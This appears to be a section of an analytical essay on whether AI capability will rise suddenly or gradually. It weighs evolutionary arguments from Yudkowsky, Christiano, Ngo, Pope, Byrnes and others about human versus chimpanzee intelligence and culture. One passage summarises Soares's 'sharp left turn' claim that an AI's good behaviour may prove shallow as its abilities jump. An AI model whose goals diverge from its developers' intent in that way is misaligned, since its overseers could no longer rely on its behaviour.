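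Grace's reply shows that the inference from similar brains fails, but not that AI will cross the human range slowly. One commenter on her post asked whether computers might quickly become better versions of the same design. Grace answered that the best existing AI is by definition the best design anyone has, and that it would be strange for developers to have a good design and only broken copies of it. Scaling weakens this answer, because a developer can train a much larger model of the same design without fixing a broken copy or inventing anything new. How quickly such models move through the human range depends on how much ability each increase in scale adds. That can't be estimated from the differences between people, because so little of the variation comes from brain size.

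In a separate thread under the post, a commenter guessed that general intelligence is of little use to an animal until that intelligence is close to the human level. Grace replied that such a trait should divide animals into those with a lot of it and those with none, as flight does. She said that animals instead seem to be spread across a wide range of intelligence, but that she might be wrong about this.

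## Why humans pulled ahead: selection pressure and culture

The results of intelligence differ sharply between species, even if intelligence itself varies gradually across the animal kingdom. People have walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks. The two lineages separated six or seven million years ago, about one percent of the time since the first animals appeared. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes this contrast as the usual evidence for a discontinuous AI takeoff. Takeoff is the period in which AI's effects go from modest to transformative. It is continuous if it follows earlier trends and discontinuous if it far exceeds them.

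### The argument from humans and chimpanzees

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the argument as a dialogue in his 2008 blog post *Surprised by Brains*. Two observers who have never seen intelligence discuss the first humans. The Believer predicts that brains with language will design complex machines within centuries, although natural selection takes hundreds of thousands of years to produce them. The Skeptic replies that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without designing any. The Skeptic adds that if humans do manage it, chimpanzees should manage it 95 percent as well, since they share 95 percent of their genome with humans.

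Yudkowsky wanted to show only that the Skeptic could reason sensibly and still get the wrong answer. In what appears to be his own reply under the post, he agreed that this was a surface analogy, meant to counter absurdity bias, the habit of dismissing a prediction because it sounds strange. The Believer can't say why chimpanzees fell behind either, and suggests only possible explanations. For example, what an animal learns while growing up may help it learn more, or chimpanzees may lack a single part that makes a difference as large as that between walking and flying.

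Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, developed the comparison into a fuller argument. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Humans are far more capable than chimpanzees, and much of the difference lies in how well individual brains work.
2. Little evolutionary time separates the two species, and their brains have nearly all the same parts.
3. Natural selection worked by the same blind trial and error throughout, so the gains did not come from an improvement in the process that produced them.
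4. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder to reach than the last, hominin evolution would have slowed down, and the fossils show no slowdown.
5. Engineers can search for better designs far more efficiently than natural selection can, and an AI that does research can use each improvement to find the next.

He concluded that an AI trying to improve itself would either get stuck early or pass quickly through the human level and beyond.

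The evidence that evolution did not slow down is rough. By Yudkowsky's dates, 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. He admits that these are just named fossils, and that nobody has measured how much cognition improved in each interval. He also argues that if intelligence had become steadily harder to improve, other animals should have nearly caught up with us. He compares this to poison, which millions of species have, but which no species has developed so well that it displaced the rest.

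Yudkowsky also uses a standard result from population genetics. A mutation whose bearers leave a fraction s more offspring than average has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2·ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. With s = 0.03 and N = 500,000, the mutation has a 6 percent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. With s = 0.003, the chance is 0.6 percent and the spread takes ten times as long. If each improvement to the brain had benefited hominins much less than the one before, brain evolution would soon have almost stopped. But the formula measures benefit in offspring rather than ability, and Yudkowsky concedes that sexual selection could have given slightly cleverer hominins many more children. In that case, cognitive gains could have shrunk while selection remained just as strong.

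The argument is weakest where it moves from evolution to engineering. Yudkowsky imagines that engineers take eighty years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus*. He would then be astonished if they needed another ninety to match *Homo sapiens*, because natural selection took far longer over the first stage than the second. This assumes that engineers build minds in roughly the order that evolution did, but language models learned to write essays and computer programs from human text without passing through a stage that resembled *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky allowed for such shortcuts, citing chess programs, but he expected them to be narrow.

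### More brain or better algorithms

Yudkowsky attributed most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans to better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information, although others often cite the comparison as evidence that scaling alone crosses thresholds. He argued that selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold had been enough to produce a human, the change would have taken much less time. He saw no fixed amount of computing power at which AI would cross a threshold, because every improvement in algorithms changes what a given computer can achieve.

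This view is in some tension with the anatomy. Yudkowsky accepts that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains. He argues that this is because complex machinery evolves slowly. A mutation that helps only in combination with another can't spread until the other is common, so a few hundred thousand generations allow little more than adjustments. His view therefore requires adjustments that are too small to show in the gross anatomy but important enough to account for most of human ability. This is possible, but the neuron counts fit at least as well with the simpler view that brain size accounts for much of human ability.

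His argument from brain growth is more original. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19 percent. If more thinking would bring little further benefit, selection should favour a smaller brain that saves the energy. Hominin brains grew instead, so the benefit of more thinking must have been worth the extra energy. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. For example, when lighting becomes more efficient, people may buy so much more of it that their total spending on it rises.

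Better food could also explain why brains grew. If meat or cooking, for example, made energy easier to get, hominins could have evolved larger brains without any improvement in algorithms. Brain growth shows that the benefits of a larger brain outweighed the drawbacks, but not which of the two changed. Still, human evolution counts against the pessimistic view that every step up in AI's intelligence requires vastly more hardware, because the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take a brain a hundred times as large.

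### What chimpanzee evolution was selecting for

In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Paul Christiano accepted that humans had pulled ahead quickly but disputed what this implies for AI. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, quotes the central passage in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) and calls the argument the changing selection pressures argument. Christiano argues that chimpanzee evolution is "not primarily selecting for making and using technology", for doing science or for accumulating culture. Chimpanzees succeed by finding food, avoiding injury and dealing with other chimpanzees, and these tasks draw only a little on the abilities that later gave humans their advantage. It would therefore be unsurprising if simple changes made chimpanzees much better at technology.

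Selection had barely acted on such abilities until hominins began to benefit from them, and then the easy improvements came quickly. The change looks like a jump on a graph of all animal evolution, but it could be a steady climb if the graph starts when selection for these abilities began.

Christiano thinks AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness at every stage, so they should pick up the easy improvements as they go. He also compared humans and chimpanzees on the tasks that chimpanzees evolved to do. Humans are better at these too, but the difference is much smaller.

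Christiano gives two reasons why natural selection did little to favor culture. It can't favor skills for their future value to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, and an animal that passes on knowledge hardly benefits from doing so, even if its group benefits enormously.

Christiano's continuous takeoff is still very fast. He defined it as one in which world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown.

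Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this reply. He thought selection on hominin brains had almost certainly intensified, because brains are more likely to decide competition between humans than competition between scorpions. Since stronger selection with steady returns would explain the fast rise, he did not claim that the rise proves increasing returns. His argument depends only on returns not having fallen sharply. He and Christiano disagree less about human evolution than their conclusions about AI suggest.

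In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated whether AI capability would rise suddenly or gradually. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as the heir to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued the gradualist side in 2008. Yudkowsky held that some small changes to a mind's design bring large gains in ability. Christiano answered that chimpanzees are nearly useless to humans because nothing ever optimized them to be useful. He argued that an AI with roughly a chimpanzee's general ability, if developers trained it for useful work, should already have a good part of the value of a human-level system.

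However, Sutskever's examples of mathematics and programming show that human abilities go well beyond anything that selection favoured, even in humans. If general ability arises as a by-product of selection for something narrower, selecting for usefulness does not guarantee that usefulness will rise smoothly. Christiano's defenders can reply that selection did favour learning from others, and that such learning leads to mathematics after enough generations. Chatbots succeeded commercially while still making elementary mistakes, which fits Christiano's prediction that weak systems would be valuable. But those chatbots had learned from human writing, so they can't show how useful a mind at that level would be without it.

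### Would simple changes have been enough?

Ngo wrote *Continuing the takeoffs debate* because Christiano's short argument had been influential but had attracted almost no criticism. He divided the argument into two questions. The first was whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and he gave a 50 percent chance that they would have. The second was whether people will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AI systems, and he gave a 30 percent chance that they will.

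Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture. He put 40 percent on culture being of little use to a species until its other skills are good enough. He put 45 percent on the explanation closest to Christiano's, that culture would have been useful but individual selection failed to favour it. Selection might fail in this way because a speaker needs a listener, listeners need some protection against lies, and the benefits may go to others. He put the remaining 15 percent on cultural skills being complex and hard to evolve, as infants' ability to acquire language might suggest.

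Ngo doubted that the problem of cooperation could be the full explanation, because animals have often overcome it. Altruism can begin among relatives, who share genes, and then spread. The biologist Kevin Laland has suggested that language began in the same way. Still, Ngo found it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection would give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

His doubts about developers start with the history of their field, in which researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published an influential critique in 1969. Developers also understand little of what goes on inside the networks they train, which makes a major insight easier to miss. And they may have to train systems on tasks that are easy to score and hope that the skills carry over to what they want. They would then be selecting for something other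 than usefulness, as natural selection does.

An oversight would matter more if computing power kept growing before researchers corrected it. Suppose they find a method that changes a scaling law's exponent from −0.05 to −0.1. The method's benefit grows with compute, C. It would cut loss by 29 percent if they found it when C was 1,000, and by half if they found it when C was a million. A new kind of scaling like the one Sutskever hopes for would therefore cause a bigger jump if it came late.

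The replies to Ngo show how hard it is to draw a conclusion from this evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thought that Ngo had moved too little towards a fast takeoff. If Christiano's view requires both answers to be yes, it has only a 15 percent chance of being right by Ngo's own figures (0.5 × 0.3, if the two are independent), which leaves 85 percent for Yudkowsky's. Ngo answered that people this many levels into an argument become less and less sure that they are arguing about the right thing.

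Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from the question about animals. If simple changes to chimpanzees can produce culture, then simple changes to neural networks might also bring large gains, which favours a fast takeoff. He thought such changes to chimpanzees obviously existed, since humans evolved. In his view, the argument depends on what was selected for, not on how clever the selecting process was. He compared it to his own education. A student who has learned a lot of physics will pick up abstract algebra unusually fast. Someone who measures only the student's algebra sees a sudden jump, although the student's ability in physics grew steadily.

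Shah asked Ngo whether a monkey with a mutation for a little more culture would have more young. If not, selection would not have favoured the mutation. Shah also expected that monkeys bred specifically for progress towards a technological civilization would get there more gradually than humans did, while Ngo leaned slightly the other way. Nobody has run this experiment, which would take many thousands of years.

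### Culture as a rival cause

In Yudkowsky's first premise, individual brains account for much of human success. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, attributes most of it to cumulative culture, the knowledge that people pass on and improve until it exceeds what any of them could have invented alone. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers were as intelligent as the local Yandruwandha people, who lived there comfortably. The explorers copied them in eating nardoo, a fern, but apparently didn't copy the preparation that made it safe, and most of the party at the final camp died. Henrich's view fits the tests in which small children matched chimpanzees on physical problems and beat them at social learning.

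Human culture could have taken off abruptly even if the underlying skills improved gradually. In 2012, Hannah Lewis and Laland simulated groups that invented, modified, combined and lost cultural traits. The accuracy of copying affected the build-up of culture more than the rate of invention did. Ngo illustrates the effect with a chain of people copying a skill. If each person copies it correctly with probability p, the average number of attempts up to and including the first failure is 1/(1 − p). The table gives this average for several values of p, along with the chance of copying a fifty-step technique without error, given probability p of copying each step correctly.

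| Chance of a correct copy | Average length of the chain | Chance of copying fifty steps without error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 20 | 8% |
| 99% | 100 | 61% |

Raising the accuracy of copying from 90 to 95 percent halves the error rate, which doubles the length of the chain. For a complicated technique, the same small improvement makes a perfect copy about fifteen times as likely. This suggests an answer to the Skeptic of 2008, which is that apes that traded ideas 95 percent as well as humans might keep far less than 95 percent of what humans keep.

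However, these quantities all rise smoothly, though steeply as errors become rare. One commenter on Ngo's post also pointed out that some skills are easier to copy than others. Each skill might become teachable rather suddenly, but if different skills do so at different levels of accuracy, the number of skills a group can maintain rises gradually. Ngo agreed that the example gives an intuition but proves nothing. He thought accuracy probably mattered more when skills build on one another, so that losing one makes others impossible.

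A true threshold appears if people pass skills on to more than one learner. Suppose each person who knows a skill teaches it to 1.08 others on average. With 90 percent accuracy, each generation has 0.972 times as many skilled people as the last, and a skill that starts with one inventor reaches about 36 people in total before it dies out. With 95 percent accuracy, the factor is 1.026, and a skill that survives its first few generations can spread through the whole population. A small improvement in copying can therefore determine whether a group keeps its knowledge.

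Yudkowsky applies the same mathematics to self-improving AI. In the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because some of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. So growth continues only if the factor stays above 1, and its speed depends on the delay between rounds. If each round of teaching multiplies the number who have a skill by 1.026, that number doubles in 27 rounds. This takes almost 700 years if a round lasts a human generation of 25 years, and less than a month if it lasts a day.

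Group size can also create a threshold. In a 2004 model by Henrich, everyone in a group of N people tries to copy the most skilled member. Most fall short, by a typical amount α, but results vary with a spread β, and occasionally someone does better than the person they copied. Average skill rises only if ln N is greater than α/β − 0.577. The group needs about 616 people if α is seven times β, and about 1,670 for a harder skill where α is eight times β. Smaller groups slowly lose the skill, however intelligent their members are. Henrich used this to explain why Tasmanians appear to have lost bone tools and other technology after rising seas cut them off from the mainland. Other anthropologists attribute the simpler toolkit to local conditions.

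### Models that start with a culture

If culture accounts for most of the human lead, AI is unlikely to repeat the same jump, because language models start with access to human culture. An ape that could learn from speech would have had nobody to learn from, so there was little selection for that ability, and without it culture could not build up. AI developers already have the internet, which holds a large part of what people have written down, and each better model can make more use of it. The gains from that knowledge should therefore come as models improve, unless the ability to use it has a threshold.

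The writer Magnus Vinding goes further in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020). He argues that symbolic language and cumulative technology are steps from zero to one, which no later species or machine can repeat. He considers going from no physics to modern physics a larger step than any refinement of modern physics could be. He attributes the late arrival of science and advanced technology largely to culture, because early humans presumably could learn mathematics about as well as people today but had nobody to teach them. He thinks people who credit individual brains with this shared achievement will overestimate what a better "brain" inside one machine could do.

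He uses chess to question how far ability can rise above the human level. A beginner has a rating of about 300, the best human rating ever is 2,882, and some estimates put perfect play at around 3,600. By this measure, the best player is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. But ratings depend on who beats whom, and strong players draw most of their games, which limits how high a rating can go in a way that has no equivalent in science.

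Yudkowsky had considered the one-time-gain argument seven years earlier and worked through a series of objections and replies. Humans may have crossed a threshold in communication but be only 1 percent of the way past it, since they can't copy a complete skill from one brain to another as computers can copy a program. One reply is that going from no accumulation of knowledge to a little may matter much more than going from a little to a lot. If so, it is hard to explain why the printing press was followed by an industrial revolution that brought larger gains than writing had. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that hominins had crossed real thresholds, but he found it very hard to believe that such a young species had already crossed all the important ones.

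Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, connects culture with scaling more directly. Before language, an animal's training data was limited to what it could experience in one lifetime. With language, the data available to each learner grew with population size and the number of past generations. Having more to learn made larger brains more worthwhile, so brain growth and culture reinforced each other. Cannell regards this as a change in how learning scales, and he expects such changes to be rare. Making a network bigger brings new skills but doesn't automatically bring another such change. He expects digital minds to differ from humans mostly in speed.

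Of all the versions, Cannell's comes closest to the precedent that Sutskever wanted from the brain-size chart. It identifies a new way of turning a resource, other people's experience, into ability, and it doesn't depend on a special slope in the fossil data. Pre-training on internet text already exploits the human version of this change, but it doesn't give AI models a culture of their own, in which they discover things, pass them on and build on them. Digital copying is almost free of errors, so the thresholds in copying accuracy wouldn't hold back such a culture. Its pace would depend on how fast the models could make and check discoveries worth copying.

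Culture also affects whether one AI system would pull far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky notes that hominins outpaced chimpanzees partly because their genetic improvements could not spread into the chimpanzee gene pool. Ideas spread between countries much more easily than genes spread between species, which is why poorer countries can grow fast by importing technology. If AI developers learn from one another, the whole field could advance quickly without any system gaining a lead like that of humans over chimpanzees. If they keep their methods secret, or if the methods don't transfer between different designs, the comparison with separate species fits better.

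### Larger brains without selection for larger brains

Both sides of the debate assume that hominin brains grew because selection favoured intelligence, at least in the later stages. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) showed that a mathematical model can produce this growth without direct selection for brain size or skill. In the model, a female divides her energy at each age between her brain, her ovarian follicles and the rest of her body. Her brain uses part of its energy to learn and remember skills, which she uses to obtain more energy. Her number of offspring depends only on her follicles.

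Selection therefore acts directly only on follicle count. Brains evolve to be larger because development links the two traits, so that under the right conditions, mutations that lead to a larger brain also lead to more follicles later in life. Those conditions include a challenging environment where individuals must find food mostly by their own skill, and returns to learning that diminish only weakly. If returns diminish strongly, the model produces the smaller brains of earlier hominins. By changing only these conditions and the way partners' skills combine, González-Forero roughly reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. In the run that ended with *Homo sapiens*, adult brain mass rose from about 0.6 to 1.3 kg.

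"Without direct selection" means that the model's fitness formula contains only follicles and a constant chance of survival, not brain size. Brains still help their owners indirectly, through skill and energy, and when González-Forero counted such effects, he found that selection favoured larger brains for much of the run. The result therefore shows that evolution can produce very different brains under the same target of selection if the benefits of learning change, not that intelligence was useless to hominins.

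This complicates Christiano's reply, which depends on a change in what evolution selected for. In the model, evolution always selects for fertility, and what changes is how development turns effort into fertility. The AI counterpart would be a fixed training target, with new data or a new environment making further learning more worthwhile. Developers who aim steadily at usefulness could then still see capability rise rapidly. But brain size in the model rises gradually, apart from an immediate increase that occurs because González-Forero switches the conditions suddenly for convenience. The rest of the growth takes a few million years if each mutation needs about 500 generations to spread.

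The model is heavily simplified. It includes only females, who reproduce by cloning. Mutations are rare and have tiny effects, and newborns always have the same brain size. Culture is only an interpretation of the model's weakly diminishing returns, which could arise if skilled individuals can keep learning from their group's accumulated knowledge. The model itself contains no such knowledge. The outcome also depends on the starting point, and with some ancestors the conditions that otherwise lead to *Homo sapiens* make the brain disappear. Unlike in real people, fertility begins before the last growth spurt. González-Forero says he has shown why human-sized brains could have evolved, but that the question of why they did remains open.

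### What an observer is bound to find

All these arguments are subject to an observation selection effect, which Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined in 2012. Any species that wonders how hard it is to evolve intelligence lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. It will find a rise in ability in its own past whether such a rise happens on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion. The rise on Earth is therefore weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

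The effect also weakens Yudkowsky's argument from the absence of rivals. The first species with cumulative culture can go from farming to evolutionary theory in about ten thousand years, which is too short for another lineage to catch up. The first species to look for intellectual equals will therefore probably find none, whether or not intelligence becomes harder to improve.

The timing of events is more informative. Yudkowsky, drawing on Shulman and Bostrom and on earlier work by Hanson, illustrates this with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which normally takes much longer than that. The very few who succeed will have opened the locks at roughly even intervals, so the intervals don't show which lock was hardest. In general, if n very unlikely steps all happen within time T, the average gap between them is T/(n + 1), or 50 minutes in this example.

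Suppose that life on Earth has a window of five billion years and that intelligence required five such steps. The average gap between steps is then more than 800 million years. The chance that a given step took no more than five million years, roughly the time since the first australopithecines, is about 0.5 percent. The chance that it took no more than fifty million years is about 5 percent. So the last stretch, from apes to humans, was probably not an extremely unlikely step. This supports Yudkowsky's view that this stretch was fairly easy for natural selection, unless the conditions for it had been in place since much earlier primates or mammals, which would make the wait longer than the hominin fossils suggest.

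Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits, partly solves this problem. Humans would exist even if octopuses and crows were poor problem-solvers, so a selection effect doesn't guarantee that we would see their abilities. Those abilities therefore suggest that a simple animal with a nervous system can evolve into a clever one without extraordinary luck. But they don't show how hard the evolutionary steps were before the lineages split. Octopuses, crows and people all inherited complex cells from the same ancestors, so all three would have them even if such cells first arose by an extraordinary accident.

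Convergent evolution also cannot show how likely the final stage was. Humpback whales copy songs and chimpanzees copy ways of using tools, so social learning evolved more than once. However, language and rapidly accumulating technology have appeared only in the human lineage. Neanderthals may have had some of both, but they were close relatives who had inherited most of the same brain, so they add little independent evidence.

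## How natural selection differs from gradient descent

Arguments from human evolution usually use natural selection as an analogy for AI training. Both improve a design through many small steps, without a plan for the finished product. But they differ in what changes at each step, how much information guides the change, and how much of the result lasts. These differences affect whether anything like the human jump in capability could happen in AI.

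### One step of each process

Natural selection acts on genes. According to *Evolution explains the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes* (2025), each child is born with about 100 new mutations, most of which have no effect on survival. A list of these mutations, with their positions and the new DNA letters, would take a few hundred bytes. The only feedback on them is the number of offspring the child has. If that number can be anything from zero to seven, it carries at most three bits of information, and much of the variation is due to luck. Genes that helped become slightly more common, and reproduction shuffles them into new combinations.

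OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens in batches of about 3.2 million, or roughly 94,000 steps of gradient descent. Hominins have gone through something like 250,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees, so the two processes took a broadly similar number of steps. But each training step used millions of predictions with known correct answers to calculate which way to adjust all 175 billion parameters at once. Testing the parameters one at a time would take 175 billion trials to get the same information.

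Selection can follow a slope too. In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande derived an equation for it that looks much like gradient descent, in a paper that applied it to brain and body size:

Gradient descent: change in parameters = −η × (gradient of the loss)

Selection: change in average traits = G × (gradient of the logarithm of average fitness)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. G is a table of how much heritable variation a population has in each trait and how the traits vary together. If genes for a larger body also tend to enlarge the brain, selection for larger bodies enlarges both. A population therefore moves towards higher fitness, but only in directions in which its members already differ genetically. It can move in a new direction only after mutations create variation in that direction.

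A population carries many versions of a gene at once, while training overwrites a single set of parameters, so learning something new can erase what the network learned earlier. Evolution also needed every ancestor to survive and breed, so selection could never redesign a brain by passing through stages that didn't work. A partly trained network can be useless without harming the final result, and researchers can discard a design and start again.

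Reinforcement learning makes gradient descent somewhat more like natural selection. When a model works on a problem for an hour and gets a single score at the end, its feedback is almost as sparse as an animal's. Even then, the training program uses the score to adjust every parameter in a calculated direction, and it can score thousands of attempts in a day.

### An outer search and an inner learner

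In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2021) distinguishes two algorithms at work when researchers train a program to play Pac-Man. The inner algorithm takes the pixels on the screen as input and chooses moves. The outer algorithm, probably some form of gradient descent, edits the inner one so that it tends to play better. When the human brain evolved, natural selection was the outer algorithm and the brain was the inner one.

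A brain keeps learning throughout life, though, while a trained Pac-Man program usually doesn't. Selection supplied the machinery for learning, but an adult's knowledge of French or carpentry comes from years of practice. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes therefore prefers to compare the genome to the code that researchers write to train a network, within-lifetime learning to the training run, and an adult to the trained network. Evolution is then most like the search for better code. Researchers do most of this search themselves and automate only small parts, such as trying out different settings.

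If a training run resembles evolution, capability should grow slowly for a long time, then jump once training produces a network that learns on its own faster than it learns through gradient descent. The human case gives no reason to expect such a jump during a training run that instead resembles a single lifetime. A sudden gain would then have to come from a better design or from a new way for learners to pass on what they know.

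Training a language model partly resembles evolution and partly resembles learning within a lifetime. OpenAI's researchers described GPT-3's pre-training as an outer loop and its ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt as an inner loop, which fits the comparison with evolution. Pre-training also resembles schooling, because the text contains what earlier people discovered. But the comparison with a lifetime fits the mechanics best, because gradient descent stores detailed knowledge in parameters much as experience stores it in synapses. The genome is far too small to hold knowledge in such detail.

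### The genome bottleneck

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the genome fits into about 775 megabytes. That information has to cover the liver and the immune system as well as the brain.

The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, notes that synaptic strength seems to come in a limited number of levels, though researchers debate how many. If there are 16, each synapse holds four bits, and all the synapses together hold 50 to 500 terabytes. That is roughly 65,000 to 650,000 times the capacity of the genome, not counting information about which neuron connects to which.

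Genes can therefore specify general rules, such as which types of cell connect and how readily the connections change, but not the strengths of most individual connections. Such rules are enough for a foal to walk within hours of birth and for a spider to build a web without being taught. But a chimpanzee that has spent forty years learning where and when each tree in its forest bears fruit can't pass that knowledge on through its genes. Its young have to learn it again, perhaps with some help from watching their mother.

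A trained network has no such bottleneck, because a copy of it has everything the original learned in training. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits per second can copy in about half a minute.

The same arithmetic shows how little the design changed between apes and humans. *Evolution explains the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes* puts the difference at 44 million base pairs, or 22 million mutations in each lineage if both changed equally. If each mutation changed one letter, a compressed list of the human mutations would take less than 30 megabytes, and most of them were probably neutral. On Byrnes's mapping, they correspond to a modest edit of the training code. This shows that a small change in design can have very large consequences, but the size of the edit doesn't show whether it mainly enlarged the brain or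 improved the brain's algorithms.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced the phrase "sharp left turn" in a 2022 post that Byrnes quotes at length. Soares expects that some team will eventually build an AI that generalizes far enough beyond its training, and well enough, to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. The AI would probably not need specific training for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the Moon without being selected for rocket engineering. In a later post, Soares describes the turn as the moment when a system "slides into the 'AGI' capabilities well" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). The metaphor suggests that a system's capabilities grow quickly once it gets close enough to AGI.

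The phrase also covers a second claim, about alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Selection shaped apes to leave descendants, but people who understand this still use contraception. Soares expects an AI's good behaviour to prove similarly shallow when its abilities suddenly increase. This second claim could be true even if abilities grew slowly, so the first claim is the one that matters for sudden gains. The Moon landing is weak evidence for the first claim, because people with roughly modern brains lived for at least 100,000 years before anyone built a rocket.

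### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, traces the human jump in capability to the genome bottleneck. He argues that in most species, each generation performs billions of steps of learning, but nearly everything it learned is lost when it dies, and only a slight shift in the mix of genes remains. Human culture changed this by passing some of the learning to the next generation.

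To estimate the effect, he assumes that the brain makes two updates a second. That is about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, during which the gene pool updates once. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the shared culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

These numbers are assumptions. An "update" to a brain may record only something trivial, such as where someone left a knife, while a generation of selection tests a whole population. But even if Pope's figure were a thousand times too high, culture would still be a hundred times faster. The long delay between modern brains and modern technology is a harder problem for him, because it suggests that passing on knowledge was not enough without accurate copying or large enough groups.

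Pope continues that AI developers put most of their computing power into a single large run and copy the result, rather than training billions of networks for a lifetime each, deleting them all and then making one small change to the code. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the compute, and Pope doubts that all of GPT-4's tuning together used as much compute as the final run. He also cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method that trains a network to be a good learner. It used 10 to 40 times as much compute on its inner loop as on its outer loop, but later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance.

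Pope concedes that developers waste some compute because they usually train each new model from scratch. He thinks the waste is small because each leading model uses several times the compute of the last. If each model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used about 11 percent of the newest model's compute. If each uses twice as much, the earlier models together used almost as much as the newest. In that case, reusing the earlier training would roughly double the effective compute, which is useful but far less than a factor of 100,000.

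He doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, since AI systems could speed up AI research or gather new training data much faster than human scientists do. But he expects either process to produce a smaller relative jump than culture did. Developers can also experiment with both processes on current systems, so they would have some warning.

### Objections to Pope

Pope concludes that if we understand why human capabilities jumped, and that cause is absent from AI, forecasters have no reason to cite evolution. He compares it to a car company run by "insane space clowns", whose cars explode because the clowns use landmines as hubcaps, so other manufacturers can learn nothing from the explosions. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, since some detail of the mechanism nearly always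 differs. A reply to Mowshowitz says the example was about situations that look alike but have entirely different causes.

Pope's logic is sound here, but it depends on a settled explanation of the human jump, and nobody has one. Pope sums up one objection to his biology as "many other animals also transmit information via non-genetic means". Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. If such channels were widespread, it is odd that such an enormous advantage went unused for so long. Perhaps humans gained a particular invention, such as symbolic language, rather than a wider channel. The human jump would then look more like a discovery, and discoveries can be sudden. Defenders of Pope can answer that imitation passes on specific habits, while only language can carry general knowledge about the world. But that would mean language made the difference, and AI may still lack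 some comparable invention.

The most substantial objection comes from Byrnes, who agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He divides cultural progress into three parts: people generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on those. Pope's account covers the sharing of ideas, where language models are much closer to humans than other animals are. Byrnes thinks it leaves out selection and the open-ended building that follows.

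His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although they received no new data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, also improved without outside data, but the rules of chess determined who won each game. In mathematics, AI systems can use proof assistants, programs that check whether a formal proof is valid. Human mathematicians built most of their subject without such programs because they can often judge whether an idea makes sense, and this judgment improves with practice.

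Pope suggested that an AI's progress might depend on how quickly it can collect new data. Byrnes firmly rejects this. He points out that some scientists have made far more progress than others from the same amount of measurement, and that existing papers often contain unnoticed discoveries. He admits that fields with no external test, such as moral philosophy, tend to progress slowly. This concession weakens the case for an abrupt change across all fields. If AI systems first accumulate knowledge where programs can check their work, mathematics and software should move ahead well before law or military strategy. Byrnes still expects a later advance that works in every field, because human judgment works in every field.

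In the comments on Byrnes's post, a reader argued that progress should be gradual, citing Toby Ord's estimate that the compute needed for pre-training grows as the 20th power of the desired accuracy. Byrnes answered that people today have basically the same brains as people 100,000 years ago but can do vastly more. They achieved this without any outside designer supplying larger brains or new data. So a system that learns by itself can improve without getting larger, and scaling laws for size don't show how fast it would do so.

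According to Byrnes, the publicly available models of early 2025 did not have this ability to any significant degree. A model could notice a mistake during a conversation, but its parameters stayed the same, so the correction was lost when the next conversation began. This loss is something like the death of each generation in Pope's story. It is the most serious gap in his argument, because AI developers have escaped the bottleneck for what a model learns in training but not for what it works out afterwards.

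GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens before it had to start afresh, far fewer than the 1.2 billion updates that Pope assigns to a generation of human learning. Later models can take in a million tokens or more, so the amount they discard has grown. Developers can recover some of it by training on records of the model's work. A commenter on Pope's post thought that this kind of learning had received little effort because ordinary text was so much easier to get. The commenter guessed, with great uncertainty, that the compute penalty could be kept below a factor of 100, and perhaps to about 5. If text becomes scarce, as Sutskever expects, developers will have a stronger reason to accept that penalty.

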